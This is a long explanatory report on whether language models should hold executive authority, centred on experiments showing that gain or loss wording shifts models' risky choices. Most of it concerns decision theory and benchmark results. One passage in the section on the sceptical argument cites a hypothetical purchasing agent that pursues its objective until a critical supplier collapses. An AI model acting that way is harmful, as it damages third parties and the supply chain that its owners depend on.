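# Whether language models can be trusted with executive decisions when their judgement of risk is inconsistent

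## What it means to give a language model an executive role

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Companies first used language models to draft emails and summarise documents. Some now ask them for advice on strategy, have them negotiate, or let them run parts of a business. These uses come close to executive decisions, which commit a firm's money, people or reputation under uncertainty, such as an acquisition, a budget shift or the terms of a deal.

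The main doubt in this report comes from experiments in which a model chose the safe option when the prompt described the facts one way and the risky option when it described the same facts another way, which psychologists call a framing effect. How much this matters depends on what executives do and how much of that work a company gives the model.

### What executives decide

Suppose a kitchen appliance company has lost money on its bread machines for three years, and somebody has to decide whether to close the line. Closing it would mean dismissing people, writing off equipment and annoying the shops that stock the whole range, but the company would have to spend more to keep a product that may never recover.

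This decision has little in common with a routine task. In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) compare two decisions they observed at manufacturing companies. The first is whether a painted car part has a defect, which has only two possible answers and thousands of past examples to draw on, and where a mistake does little harm. The second is where to build a new factory, a new situation with a huge range of possible answers, in which a mistake is serious. They would let an AI system run the inspection largely by itself, but for the factory they would have it screen locations and challenge the people who choose. The position paper illustrates its framework without testing it, but the contrast is useful. The bread machine decision is, if anything, harder than the factory one, because Marx and colleagues consider the factory's goal clear and measurable,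 whereas managers at the appliance maker may not even agree on whether they are protecting this year's profit or their place on store shelves.

The other difficulty is that executives often get slow, ambiguous feedback. A basketball player practising free throws sees at once whether the ball went in, and can shoot again. A company that sets up a foreign subsidiary may wait years for a result and then be unable to tell good judgement from a good economy, as *Making Better Decisions over Time*, in strategy+business, points out. Executives make some of these decisions only once in a career. Phil Rosenzweig, a professor of strategy at the Swiss business school IMD, adds in *The four categories of decision making* that when a firm enters a market or buys a rival, success means doing better than competitors, and the executives who made the choice go on to influence how it turns out. Nobody can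 judge the choice separately from the work that followed it. If the appliance maker closes its line, it will also never learn what a relaunch would have earned.

Executive decisions differ in how easily they can be reversed. A firm can undo a price cut on a bread machine much more easily than the sale of its factory. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, wrote to shareholders that decisions that are close to irreversible, which he called "one-way doors", deserve slow deliberation, while those a firm can undo should be made quickly (reported in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure*, Los Angeles Times, 2016). He complained that large companies use the slow method for both.

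All this makes a model hard to test for the job. A company can check an inspection system against thousands of known answers, but it has none for closures and acquisitions. Consistency gets attention because the company can still test it, by asking the same question twice in different words. If the model answers "close" to one version and "keep" to the other, the company knows something has gone wrong, even if it doesn't know which answer was right.

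### Four levels of delegation

The level of delegation is how much authority the model has. At the lowest level, the model advises. The chief executive of the appliance maker asks it for the arguments on both sides and a sales forecast, then decides. At the next level, the model recommends a decision for approval, such as "close the line by March and offer the equipment to a competitor", and the chief executive signs or refuses. The chief executive still has the formal power to decide, but now reacts to a proposal instead of forming one.

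At the next level, the model acts within limits. The board might let it change prices, cut production and end supply contracts worth up to $200,000 without asking, but still require a person to approve closing the line. Even so, a series of small, permitted cuts could weaken the line until closing it is the only choice left. At the highest level, the model decides alone, and the managers find out after it has closed the line and sent out the notices.

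Such scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operating the system, collaborating with it, being consulted by it, approving its riskier actions, or only observing. The paper argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable system has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A company can therefore buy a better model without giving it more power.

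Autonomy also differs from authority, a distinction that *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) draws for supply chains. Authority is which decisions a system may make, and autonomy is how independently it makes them. A model that spent a week investigating the bread machines without supervision, then wrote a memo that nobody had to follow, would have a lot of autonomy but no authority.

*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) proposes that delegation should increase only where people can verify a decision, reverse it and limit its effects well enough for what is at stake. Executive decisions tend to meet all three conditions poorly. Financial firms have also been cautious in practice. The same review cites a 2024 finding by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, that 2% of the AI uses they surveyed were fully autonomous.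 That figure is two years old, which is a long time in this field, and it covers every use of AI in the survey, most of which presumably involve far less responsibility than running a division.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, then train it further so that its continuations are useful replies. The text it receives is called the prompt, which consists of the user's question and any instructions and documents the company adds.

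The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Suppose the answer to the prompt about the bread machines must be a single word, and the model gives "close" a probability of 70% and "keep" 30%. If ten managers send the same prompt, about seven will get "close" and the rest "keep", a difference known as run-to-run variation. An operator can reduce it by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the software favour the most probable token, or by asking many times and taking the majority answer.

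Rewording the question changes the probabilities themselves, so "close" might fall from 70% to 30%. Asking the reworded question a hundred times would then produce a steady majority for "keep", which would make the answer look more reliable than it is.

Any attitude to risk in a language model's answers comes from its training and the prompt together, not from a line of code that sets it. This is one reason to expect that changing the prompt can change the attitude.

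Models also differ in how much they write before they answer. A conversational model answers directly. A reasoning model first works through the problem at length, having had further training, much of it on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result. Many current products do both, with a setting for how long to work. A reasoning model asked about the bread machines may well write out the odds and the sums. Tests are needed to show whether this makes its judgement of risk steadier, because its training mostly rewarded it on problems with a right answer, and the closure decision has none.

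### Expected value and risk attitude

Suppose a competitor offers $4 million for the bread-machine line. The alternative is a relaunch, which has a 50% chance of earning $10 million and a 50% chance of earning nothing. The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. For the relaunch that is

0.5 × $10 million + 0.5 × $0 = $5 million.

The sale has an expected value of $4 million, since it is certain. A decision-maker who cared only about expected value would relaunch.

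Many sensible people would sell. Risk attitude is how much expected value a decision-maker will give up to avoid uncertainty or to take it on. A chief executive who accepts the $4 million gives up $1 million of expected value for certainty, and is risk-averse. If the competitor raised its offer to $6 million, a chief executive who still preferred the relaunch would be giving up $1 million to take the gamble, and would be risk-seeking.

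Neither attitude is a mistake. A firm that must repay a $4 million loan next month has excellent reasons to sell. But the firm's owners can reasonably ask a decision-maker to have one consistent attitude, so that they know what they are delegating to. Each decision-maker should have a lowest price at which they would prefer a certain sale to the relaunch. If a manager accepts $4 million on the owners' behalf after reading one memo and refuses $6 million after reading another, with the odds, the payoffs and the firm's finances unchanged, the manager has no such price, and no single attitude to risk explains both choices.

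### AI chief executives in 2026

Companies have given AI systems executive titles before. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft named a program called Tang Yu as rotating chief executive of a subsidiary, and the spirits company Dictador gave a similar title to a robot called Mika. Both worked as decision-support tools, and people still made the major decisions, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO*.

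The 2026 attempts go further. In July, Gil (2026) reported in *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* that Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, wanted to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, let its AI run much of the business, and double the revenue in six months. By 9 November, Skyfall had bought three businesses and put Steve, a network of AI agents, in charge of them. (An agent is a program built around a model that can take actions as well as write.) The early results described by Stanciuc (2026) in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* are mixed. Monthly revenue at one business rose by 127.7%. At another, it was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third business was too new to assess.

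Skyfall AI calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO", but its own announcement describes a system that acts within limits, which is below the top of the scale. A human owner sets the goals and makes the critical decisions. Before any action runs, software checks it against the owner's rules and then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For instance, an owner could allow refunds of up to $30 and hold anything larger.

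The revenue figures come from the company, cover little more than two months, and are not compared with those of a similar business run by people. Steve also relies on a simulation of each business written in code, so even very good results would not show how much the language model's judgement contributed. The businesses are very small, too. A commentator in UNLEASH (2026) criticised the original plan, arguing that a firm worth under $1 million has hardly any organisation, so the AI does not have to get several hundred people to understand and follow a decision.

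Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company's agents run shops and cafés with no human decision-makers. AI developers must also decide how much to delegate to AI in their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that they disclose which go/no-go decisions, such as those on large training runs, they reserve for people.

### The sceptical argument

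A sceptic can put the case against all this in five premises.

1. Executive work needs a stable judgement of risk.
2. Language models' judgement of risk changes with the wording of the facts.
3. This instability carries over from test questions to real business decisions.
4. Human executives are a better alternative.
5. Checks and oversight cannot make up the difference.

Therefore language models should not hold executive authority.

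The most direct evidence for Premise 2 comes from *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026). Models given no extra information chose the safe option less often when the options were worded as losses than when they were worded as gains, by 27 to 79 percentage points depending on the model. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the newest ones. Premise 3 needs its own evidence, because test questions usually give clear probabilities and board papers seldom do.

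Premise 1 is more plausible for some decisions than for others. A firm that issues thousands of small refunds can tolerate erratic judgement if the errors roughly cancel out, but it sells its factory only once, so an error in that decision has no others to offset it. Stable judgement is not enough either. Sharma (2026), in *From systems of record to systems of trust*, imagines a purchasing agent that does exactly what its objective requires, squeezes a critical supplier until the supplier collapses, and disrupts the whole supply chain. The agent's judgement of risk could have been steady the whole time. Sharma sees the danger more in where boards set the limits of delegation than in how the system behaves.

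Premise 4 is a comparison between models and managers, which sceptics sometimes forget to make. If wording affects managers' decisions as much as it affects models' decisions, the experiments give no reason to prefer managers, though there may be other reasons, such as having someone to hold responsible.

The conclusion concerns authority, so it rules out letting a model make executive decisions alone or act on executive matters within set limits. It does not rule out advice or, formally, recommendations, but a chief executive who signs every recommendation unread has still handed authority to the model.

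Someone who accepts the first four premises and rejects only premise 5 can still accept delegation with conditions. The appliance maker might let a model recommend closing the bread-machine line only if it gives the same answer when the case is reworded several times, and might require a person to approve any step the firm could not reverse. The disagreement with the sceptic is then a practical one about whether those checks catch the errors that matter and whether the approver would ever say no.

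## What inconsistent risk judgement is and when it is a mistake

The sceptic's first premise is that executive work needs a stable judgement of risk. Few people dispute this in general, but some serious critics deny that it is a mistake to change an answer when the wording changes. If they are right, the inconsistency found in the experiments behind the sceptic's second premise may be harmless.

### The disease problem

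Tversky and Kahneman reported the best-known example of a framing effect in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that experts expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2-in-3 chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain program. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under one program, 400 people would die. Under the other, there was a 1-in-3 chance that nobody would die and a 2-in-3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain program.

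Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups chose between the same two programs. The first group read gain wording, which describes an outcome by what somebody keeps or wins, and the second read loss wording, which describes it by what somebody loses or misses. The students' choices therefore violated description invariance, the requirement that two descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman remarked in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that theorists find this requirement so basic that they usually assume it without stating it as an axiom.

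In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman compared the students to a traveller in the mountains. The left peak looks higher from one spot, and the right peak looks higher from the next. The traveller knows that at least one impression is wrong without knowing the height of either peak. Tversky and Kahneman noted that the comparison is limited because a choice may have nothing that corresponds to a mountain's true height.

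Each student in the 1981 study saw only one version, so the study cannot show how many individuals contradict themselves. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) gave the same people both wordings of a slightly changed disease problem, one after the other. Among those who passed a comprehension question, 71% chose the certain program under gain wording and 55% under loss wording, and about a fifth changed their answer. The gap was much smaller than in 1981, perhaps because people remember their first answer and try to match it. A language model that gets each version in a new conversation can't do this, because it has no record of its first answer.

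### Prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explained the students' choices with prospect theory, which describes how people choose and makes no claim about how they should. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, the level they treat as neutral. Each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, so losing the first $1 million feels worse than going from a $5 million loss to a $6 million loss. People also feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

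Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this. They recruited 25 graduate students, each of whom spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts, and fitted a formula to the choices. With the median estimates, the value v of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and

v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88 for losses.

Suppose the kitchen appliance company has $6 million of goods in the warehouses of a retail chain that has just gone bankrupt. It can accept a settlement and keep $2 million for certain (option A). Or it can go to court, with a 1-in-3 chance of keeping everything and a 2-in-3 chance of keeping nothing (option B). Both options have an expected value of $2 million.

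A memo in gain wording describes what the company would keep, which invites the reader to treat the $6 million as already gone. A memo in loss wording describes what the company would lose, which invites the reader to treat the $6 million as still there. With amounts in millions, and with the stated probabilities taken at face value, the formula gives these scores:

| | Option A (settle) | Option B (go to court) |
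|---|---|---|
| Gain wording | 2^0.88 = 1.84 | 1/3 × 6^0.88 = 1.61 |
| Loss wording | −2.25 × 4^0.88 = −7.62 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 6^0.88) = −7.26 |

The higher score wins, so a reader who fits the formula settles after the first memo and goes to court after the second.

The reversal comes from the exponent of 0.88. $6 million is 1.5 times as much as $4 million, but by the formula losing it feels only 1.43 times as bad, so a 2-in-3 chance of losing $6 million seems better than losing $4 million for certain. The factor of 2.25 has no effect here because it multiplies both losses equally. It matters when one option can bring either a gain or a loss. The typical student would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win about $200.

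If the exponent were 1, the two options would tie under both wordings, so a decision-maker who went strictly by expected value would never prefer A under one memo and B under the other. Someone who translated every memo into one standard form before choosing wouldn't either, though Tversky and Kahneman observed that people don't do this unprompted.

The full theory also replaces each probability with a weight, because people tend to overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. With the weights estimated in 1992, option B scores 1.63 under gain wording and −6.14 under loss wording, which makes the reversal stronger. But gain wording doesn't always go with caution. When the probabilities were small, 22 of the 25 students tended to gamble on gains and play safe against losses, and they tended to do the opposite at higher probabilities.

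### What a framing effect is not

A chief executive who would settle under both wordings, even for $1.5 million, is steadily risk-averse and shows no framing effect.

Run-to-run variation is easier to mistake for a framing effect. Suppose a model recommends settling in 70% of its runs, whichever memo it reads. If the company asks once with each memo, the two answers will differ 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), even though the wording has no influence. People's answers vary too. When the students in the 1992 study valued the same gambles in different sessions, the correlation between their two sets of answers averaged only 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. The remedy is to repeat each question, as Chandramouli and Gernand did when they tested language models, running every version of each scenario 30 times under each condition.

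They also shuffled which option came first. A model may favour the first option it sees, and if the gain memo lists the settlement first while the loss memo lists the court case first, that habit will look like a framing effect. Sensitivity to order is a separate inconsistency, and arguably a worse one than a framing effect, because the order of two options usually gives a reader even less information than the wording does.

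The hardest distinction is between a framing effect and reflection. Reflection is a change from caution to gambling, or the reverse, when a decision-maker faces real losses instead of real gains. In another of the 1981 questions, 84% of people preferred a certain $240 to a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750. The two choices involve different sums of money, so nobody contradicted themselves. Similarly, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested models on a sports team that was tied in one version and 15 points behind in the other, so the versions differed in more than wording.

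Reflection can still cost people money. The people in the 1981 study faced both choices together, and 73% took the certain gain and the risky loss. Together, these gave them a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which offered a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so was $10 better whether they won or lost. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the totals to 86 other people, all of them picked the better pair. A company that approves projects one at a time could easily make the same mistake across its budget.

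Some apparent cases of reflection involve the same final outcomes described in different ways. Tversky and Kahneman told one group to imagine being $300 richer and then to choose between a certain gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing, and 72% took the certain gain. Another group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a certain loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing, and 64% gambled. Both groups were choosing between being $400 richer for certain and an even chance of being $300 or $500 richer. A head office could produce the same effect by giving a division a large budget and then announcing a cut, instead of giving it a smaller budget and announcing a rise. A firm can detect such cases by comparing its final position under each option.

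### The money pump

Someone whose choices depend on wording can lose money and get nothing for it. Suppose the appliance company has already gone to court (option B). The person in charge reads a memo that describes the outcomes as gains, and pays a lawyer $50,000 to drop the case and settle. Before the settlement is final, the same person reads a memo that describes the outcomes as losses, and pays another $50,000 to withdraw from the settlement and go back to court. The company has spent $100,000 to return to where it started.

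Economists call this a money pump, because somebody could keep repeating it. It usually exploits a person with circular preferences, who pays for a series of exchanges and ends up with the option they started with. In this case, the changes of wording are what lead the decision-maker back to the first option.

Under the 1992 formula, the person in charge would pay. When the choice is worded as a gain, the court case is worth as much to them as keeping $1.72 million for certain, so $2 million minus a fee is clearly better. When it is worded as a loss, that figure rises to $2.22 million, so it seems worth paying $50,000 to get the case back.

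The argument depends on the fees. The two options have the same expected value, so a person who cares only about expected value is indifferent between them and, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, can settle one day and sue the next without making a mistake. But if each change costs $50,000, that person has a reason not to switch.

A real manager would probably notice paying twice, but wording can also lose a company money without any round trip. Suppose the appliance company has identical claims against two bankrupt chains and a separate offer to settle each. A model accepts $1.8 million for the first claim, described in gain wording, and refuses $2.1 million for the second, described in loss wording. Had it refused the first offer and accepted the second, the company would still have one settlement and one court case with the same odds, but $300,000 more. Nobody has to exploit the model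 for this to happen, and a reviewer who looked at either decision alone would see nothing wrong. I find this a more convincing case for the sceptic's first premise than the money pump.

When a decision is one-off, there is no similar decision to compare it with, and the harm is instead that whoever writes the memo can influence the answer by choosing the wording. For example, a manager who wants to stay in court only has to describe the options in terms of losses.

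### Objections to invariance

In *Framing effects and rationality*, the psychologists Sher and McKenzie reject description invariance in its usual form. Two statements can be logically equivalent, meaning that each is true whenever the other is, and a reader can still learn different things from them, because the writer's choice between them also conveys information. For example, people are more likely to call a cup half empty if it was full before, so a reader who sees "half empty" can infer that the cup was probably full earlier. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

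McKenzie and colleagues describe a business experiment in which people playing research supervisors gave a bigger budget to a team that had succeeded in 30 of 50 projects than to one that had failed in 20 of 50. The records are identical, but the choice can be reasonable because the wording is evidence of what the writer thinks of the team. When Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a team's record to a manager, they mentioned successes more often if the team was strong. Suppose that managers who admire a team report its successes rather than its failures 80% of the time, and other managers do so 40% of the time. A supervisor who starts out thinking both kinds of manager equally likely should put the chance that the writer admires the team at 67% after reading about successes, and at 25% after reading about failures.

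Sher and McKenzie would replace the usual requirement with a weaker one, that descriptions carrying the same information should lead to the same decision. That seems right, but it excuses less inconsistency than it might appear to. In the settlement memos, the same wording covers both options. Writing about losses might suggest that the writer is pessimistic, but that pessimism would have to be a reason to prefer the court case to the settlement, and it is hard to see why it would be. McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has shown that wording conveys information in this way for risky choices. A company testing a model can also remove any such hint by stating in the prompt that it picked the wording at random.

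The psychologist David Mandel objected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. If so, the certain program is better in the first version than in the second, and the students were right to treat the two differently. In one of his experiments, 58% chose the certain program when the outcomes were worded as gains, and 26% when they were worded as losses. When he added the word "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%.

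That reduction looks large, but it was not statistically significant with about 38 people in each group. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people in each group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" in the text. Their colleague also used "exactly" in class experiments with 250 students over two years, and 63% chose the certain program when outcomes were described as gains, compared with 25% when they were described as losses. Mandel disputed the replication in a published reply. His reading may well explain some people's answers, but people are unlikely to read a settlement for a fixed sum that way. McKenzie and colleagues also doubt that his reading applies to gambles for money.

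Another psychologist, Anton Kühberger, noticed that the description of the certain program states only half of its outcome. When he wrote that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the framing effect disappeared, which is useful to know when writing prompts. The finding is less convincing as a defence of the original answers, because a reader who knows that 600 lives are at stake can work out that 400 people would not be saved.

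The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it is sometimes rational for a choice to depend on how the options are described, because people hold conflicting values. One manager at the appliance company sees closing the bread-machine line as protecting the firm's profit, while another sees it as dismissing people who have worked there for twenty years. Both descriptions are accurate, and a thoughtful chief executive would look at the closure both ways and might lean differently each time. But McKenzie and colleagues note that Bermúdez does not use this argument to explain simple risky choices like the disease problem. The two settlement memos also involve a single value, because $2 million kept and $4 million lost are both amounts of money.

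McKenzie and colleagues have a broader objection, which I think is the strongest one.

Description invariance assumes that a rational person always has a definite preference, but people often don't. The appliance company, for example, may have no exact price in mind for its court case. Perhaps any settlement below $1.7 million is too low, any above $2.2 million is good enough, and in between, neither accepting nor refusing is better. If the wording tips the decision within that range, it does no more harm than a coin toss.

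For a single decision this is correct. Over several decisions, the company with two identical claims still ends up $300,000 short. To avoid that, a decision-maker without exact prices has to remember what it accepted before and choose consistently with it. McKenzie and colleagues accept that rational choice of this kind must depend partly on past choices. A manager can remember past decisions or look them up, but a language model in a new conversation has only what the company puts in the prompt. The owners can also prevent the shortfall by setting a minimum price in advance.

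People who show framing effects do not all regard them as errors. Kahneman proposed letting decision-makers judge whether two versions differ enough to justify different choices, and he believed that most would want to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Deborah Frisch on people who had changed their answer to the disease problem. Afterwards, 69% of them in one experiment and 47% in the other said that both versions deserved the same treatment. McKenzie and colleagues' own participants hardly changed their minds after reading arguments for and against invariance. People's own views on which differences count matter when they are making choices about their own lives, but when a manager or a model decides with other people's money, the owners have a say.

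Tversky and Kahneman warned that their value function might not apply to ruinous losses or to amounts with special significance, and companies often face such amounts. Suppose the appliance company's loan has a covenant, a condition that lets the bank demand immediate repayment if the company's assets fall too low, and that the company must keep at least $3 million of its goods to satisfy it. Settling for $2 million would then certainly ruin the company, while going to court would give it a 1-in-3 chance of survival. The gamble makes sense for the owners, at least, though the bank might prefer the settlement.

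A model that recommended court because of the covenant would be judging risk well, and a test that counted every gamble as a mistake would wrongly penalize it. But the covenant justifies going to court under both wordings, so it does not justify recommending court after one memo and a settlement after the other. If only one memo mentions the covenant, the two memos describe different decisions, and the company should want different answers.

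### Telling an error from a reasonable change

A company that gets different answers to two versions of a decision should first repeat both versions, varying the order of the options, to check that the wording caused the difference. Then it should look for a relevant fact that only one version conveys. The fact may be about the firm, such as a covenant, or about the writer, such as a manager's habit of counting successes only when a team is good. If the fact would justify the change of answer, the change is reasonable. Otherwise, it is an error, unless the owners have said that either answer is acceptable.

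When two options are almost equally good, a decision-maker may be indifferent and choose either one, so different answers to the two memos may not be a mistake. The company can check for this by making the rejected option slightly better relative to the chosen one in each version, for instance by adding $50,000 to the settlement in the loss memo and taking $50,000 off it in the gain memo. If the model still goes to court after the loss memo and still settles after the gain memo, it is giving up money because of the wording.

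A person should look for the missing fact, because a language model can write a plausible justification for either answer. In the settlement case, the search would be short because both memos give the same sums and odds.

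## How much gain and loss wording changes models' choices

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz reported that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, showed a framing effect on classic psychology questions. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so their result is now mainly of historical interest.

The sceptic's second premise needs evidence from models that a company might use. Researchers published several tests of such models in 2026, and most found that gain and loss wording changes the models' choices. Their results for reasoning models conflict, which is a problem for a company deciding what to buy, because a reasoning model is the obvious choice for difficult decisions.

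### Six conversational models

Chandramouli and Gernand wrote four scenarios modeled closely on the disease problem, each with 600 units of something at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of town equipment in a storm, and hectares of forest in a wildfire. The safe option keeps a third of the units for certain. The risky option keeps either everything or nothing. In the outbreak and the storm, the chance of keeping everything is 1 in 3, so the two options have the same expected value. In the other two, the prompt gives only a range for that chance, 10% to 50%. At the midpoint of 30%, the risky option has an expected value of 180 units, slightly less than the 200 the safe option keeps.

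At first, the outbreak and reserve fund scenarios used only gain wording, and the storm and wildfire scenarios used only loss wording. If a model took fewer risks with people in the outbreak than with trees in the wildfire, it would have seemed to be reacting to the wording. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore added a version of each scenario that gave the same facts in the opposite wording. For the reserve fund, "$200,000 is preserved for certain" became "$400,000 is lost for certain."

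Six models answered these scenarios directly with a single letter, making 11,519 choices in total. In some runs, the model could first open up to two, three or four of seven information cards on matters such as cost, timing and the worst case. The measure was the wording gap, the percentage of safe choices under gain wording minus the percentage under loss wording. The table gives the results for the original and mirrored scenarios, and each percentage is based on about 120 runs. The two columns of safe choices are for runs without cards.

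| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

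Without cards, every model showed a large gap between its choices under gain wording and under loss wording, in the same direction as the students studied in 1981. With so many repetitions, run-to-run variation could not produce gaps this large.

The cards helped most models. Chandramouli and Gernand judged whether they helped enough against a 10-point threshold, which they had set in a written plan after the first 360 runs and before the rest. A model passed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its gap lay inside 10 points. Of the 18 combinations of a model and a number of cards, two passed: GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two. Ten clearly failed, and the other six were inconclusive. Including two paraphrases of each original scenario raised the number of passing combinations to six.

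The ten-point limit is admittedly a judgement, and it may be too generous for executive decisions. With a gap of 9 points, rewording the question would change the answer roughly one time in eleven. That rate might be acceptable for small refunds, but it is high for a decision to sell a factory.

### Why the cards may have helped

Chandramouli and Gernand give several reasons to doubt that a model with a full set of board papers would mostly ignore gain and loss wording.

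Adding cards changed the prompt's format as well as its content. Models without cards answered at once, while models with cards first chose which to open and then answered. Some of the large drop between no cards and two cards may come from that extra step. The format was the same for two and four cards. From two to four cards, the gap shrank by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini.

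Most of the cards also listed risks of the gamble, including delays, unknown side effects and, for the reserve fund, a possible covenant breach if the gamble failed. Loss wording had been pushing the models towards the gamble, so these warnings could move a model back to the safe option without making it any less sensitive to wording.

The cards also mixed the two wordings. The card on benefits described what each option would keep, and the card on the worst case described what each would lose. The models opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs with three or four cards. If reading both descriptions is what helped, a company could get the same benefit by describing each option both ways in its memos, without adding any facts.

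The two options have equal expected value in two of the four scenarios, so a model could reasonably choose either, which may account for some of the remaining gaps. This explanation is weaker for GPT-4o-mini because the cards gave it reasons to prefer the safe option, yet under loss wording it gambled in 66% of runs with four cards, compared with 40% with two.

The reserve fund is the scenario closest to a business decision, and the models differed sharply on it. Once they had cards, four of the six chose the safe option at least 97% of the time under both wordings. Llama 4 Maverick chose it 99% of the time under gain wording and 87% under loss wording, and GPT-4o-mini chose it 100% and 21% of the time. A finance director who asked GPT-4o-mini how to protect a reserve would usually get opposite advice if an accurate memo described the options as losses instead of gains. With GPT-4.1, the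 director would probably notice no difference.

With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o still had a weakness in the outbreak scenario when the prompt said that 400 people would die. Excluding that scenario, their gaps were 3 points or less. The models may have seen the disease problem many times in their training data and reacted to the familiar pattern, or the explicit mention of deaths may have mattered. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test either explanation. Without cards, the gap for a single model differed by as much as 50 points between paraphrases that kept the same numbers and the same gain or loss wording. A company that tests a model with only one pair of sentences may therefore get a result that depends more on the phrasing of those sentences than on the model.

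They also gave the four original scenarios and the cards to 198 students at Penn State University. When students opened no more than one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time under gain wording and 49% under loss wording, a difference of 19 points before rounding. When they opened more cards, the wording made no clear difference.

The study's design can't establish that people are steadier than models, even though this result suggests it. The students saw no mirrored versions, so the loss-worded scenarios had different topics from the gain-worded ones. The loss-worded scenarios also always came last, when the students may have been tired. They opened at most one card in 54% of the loss-worded decisions, against 28% of the gain-worded ones. The comparison also doesn't show that reading cards made people less sensitive to wording, because students who chose to read more may have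 been more careful from the start.

### From choosing to advising

A chief executive is more likely to ask a model whether to go ahead with something than to ask for a single-letter answer, and a sensible reply may be that it is hard to say. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of question in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, using FrameBench-HPS, a set of 2,880 prompts.

The test used 240 situations in health, finance, education and careers, and law and consumer rights. In one, the user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. In another, the user is considering signing a settlement in a workplace dispute. Each situation appeared with four chances of success, from 20% to 80%, and in gain, loss and neutral wordings. For the startup, the gain wording might give a 60% chance that the investment will turn out well, and the loss wording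 a 40% chance that it will not. The model had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and rate the risk of the action from 1 to 5.

Across seven models, the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of 6,644 complete groups (32.4%). A group is one situation, with one chance of success, put to one model in all three wordings. The recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups (0.63%). All the other changes were to or from "uncertain".

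Ordinary variation between answers explains only a small part of the effect of gain and loss wording. Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the situations in a more conversational style and gave each prompt to three of the models three times. Two answers to the same prompt disagreed 7% of the time, compared with 34% for answers to the gain and loss versions.

### A changed judgement or a reluctance to commit

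The effect of the wording looks mild because the models rarely reversed their choices. An adviser who goes from "I'm not sure" to "I'd advise against it" has hardly changed their mind. The risk ratings also suggest a mild shift, rising by an average of 0.29 points on the five-point scale when the wording changed from gain to loss. That could push a borderline case into a different category without changing much else.

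But reversals are rare in FrameBench partly because models could answer "uncertain" instead of "yes" or "no", so only a big shift could reverse a recommendation. Chandramouli and Gernand's models had no middle option, so a moderate shift could appear as a reversal. Nobody knows how many of the FrameBench changes would have been reversals if the models had been forced to choose "yes" or "no".

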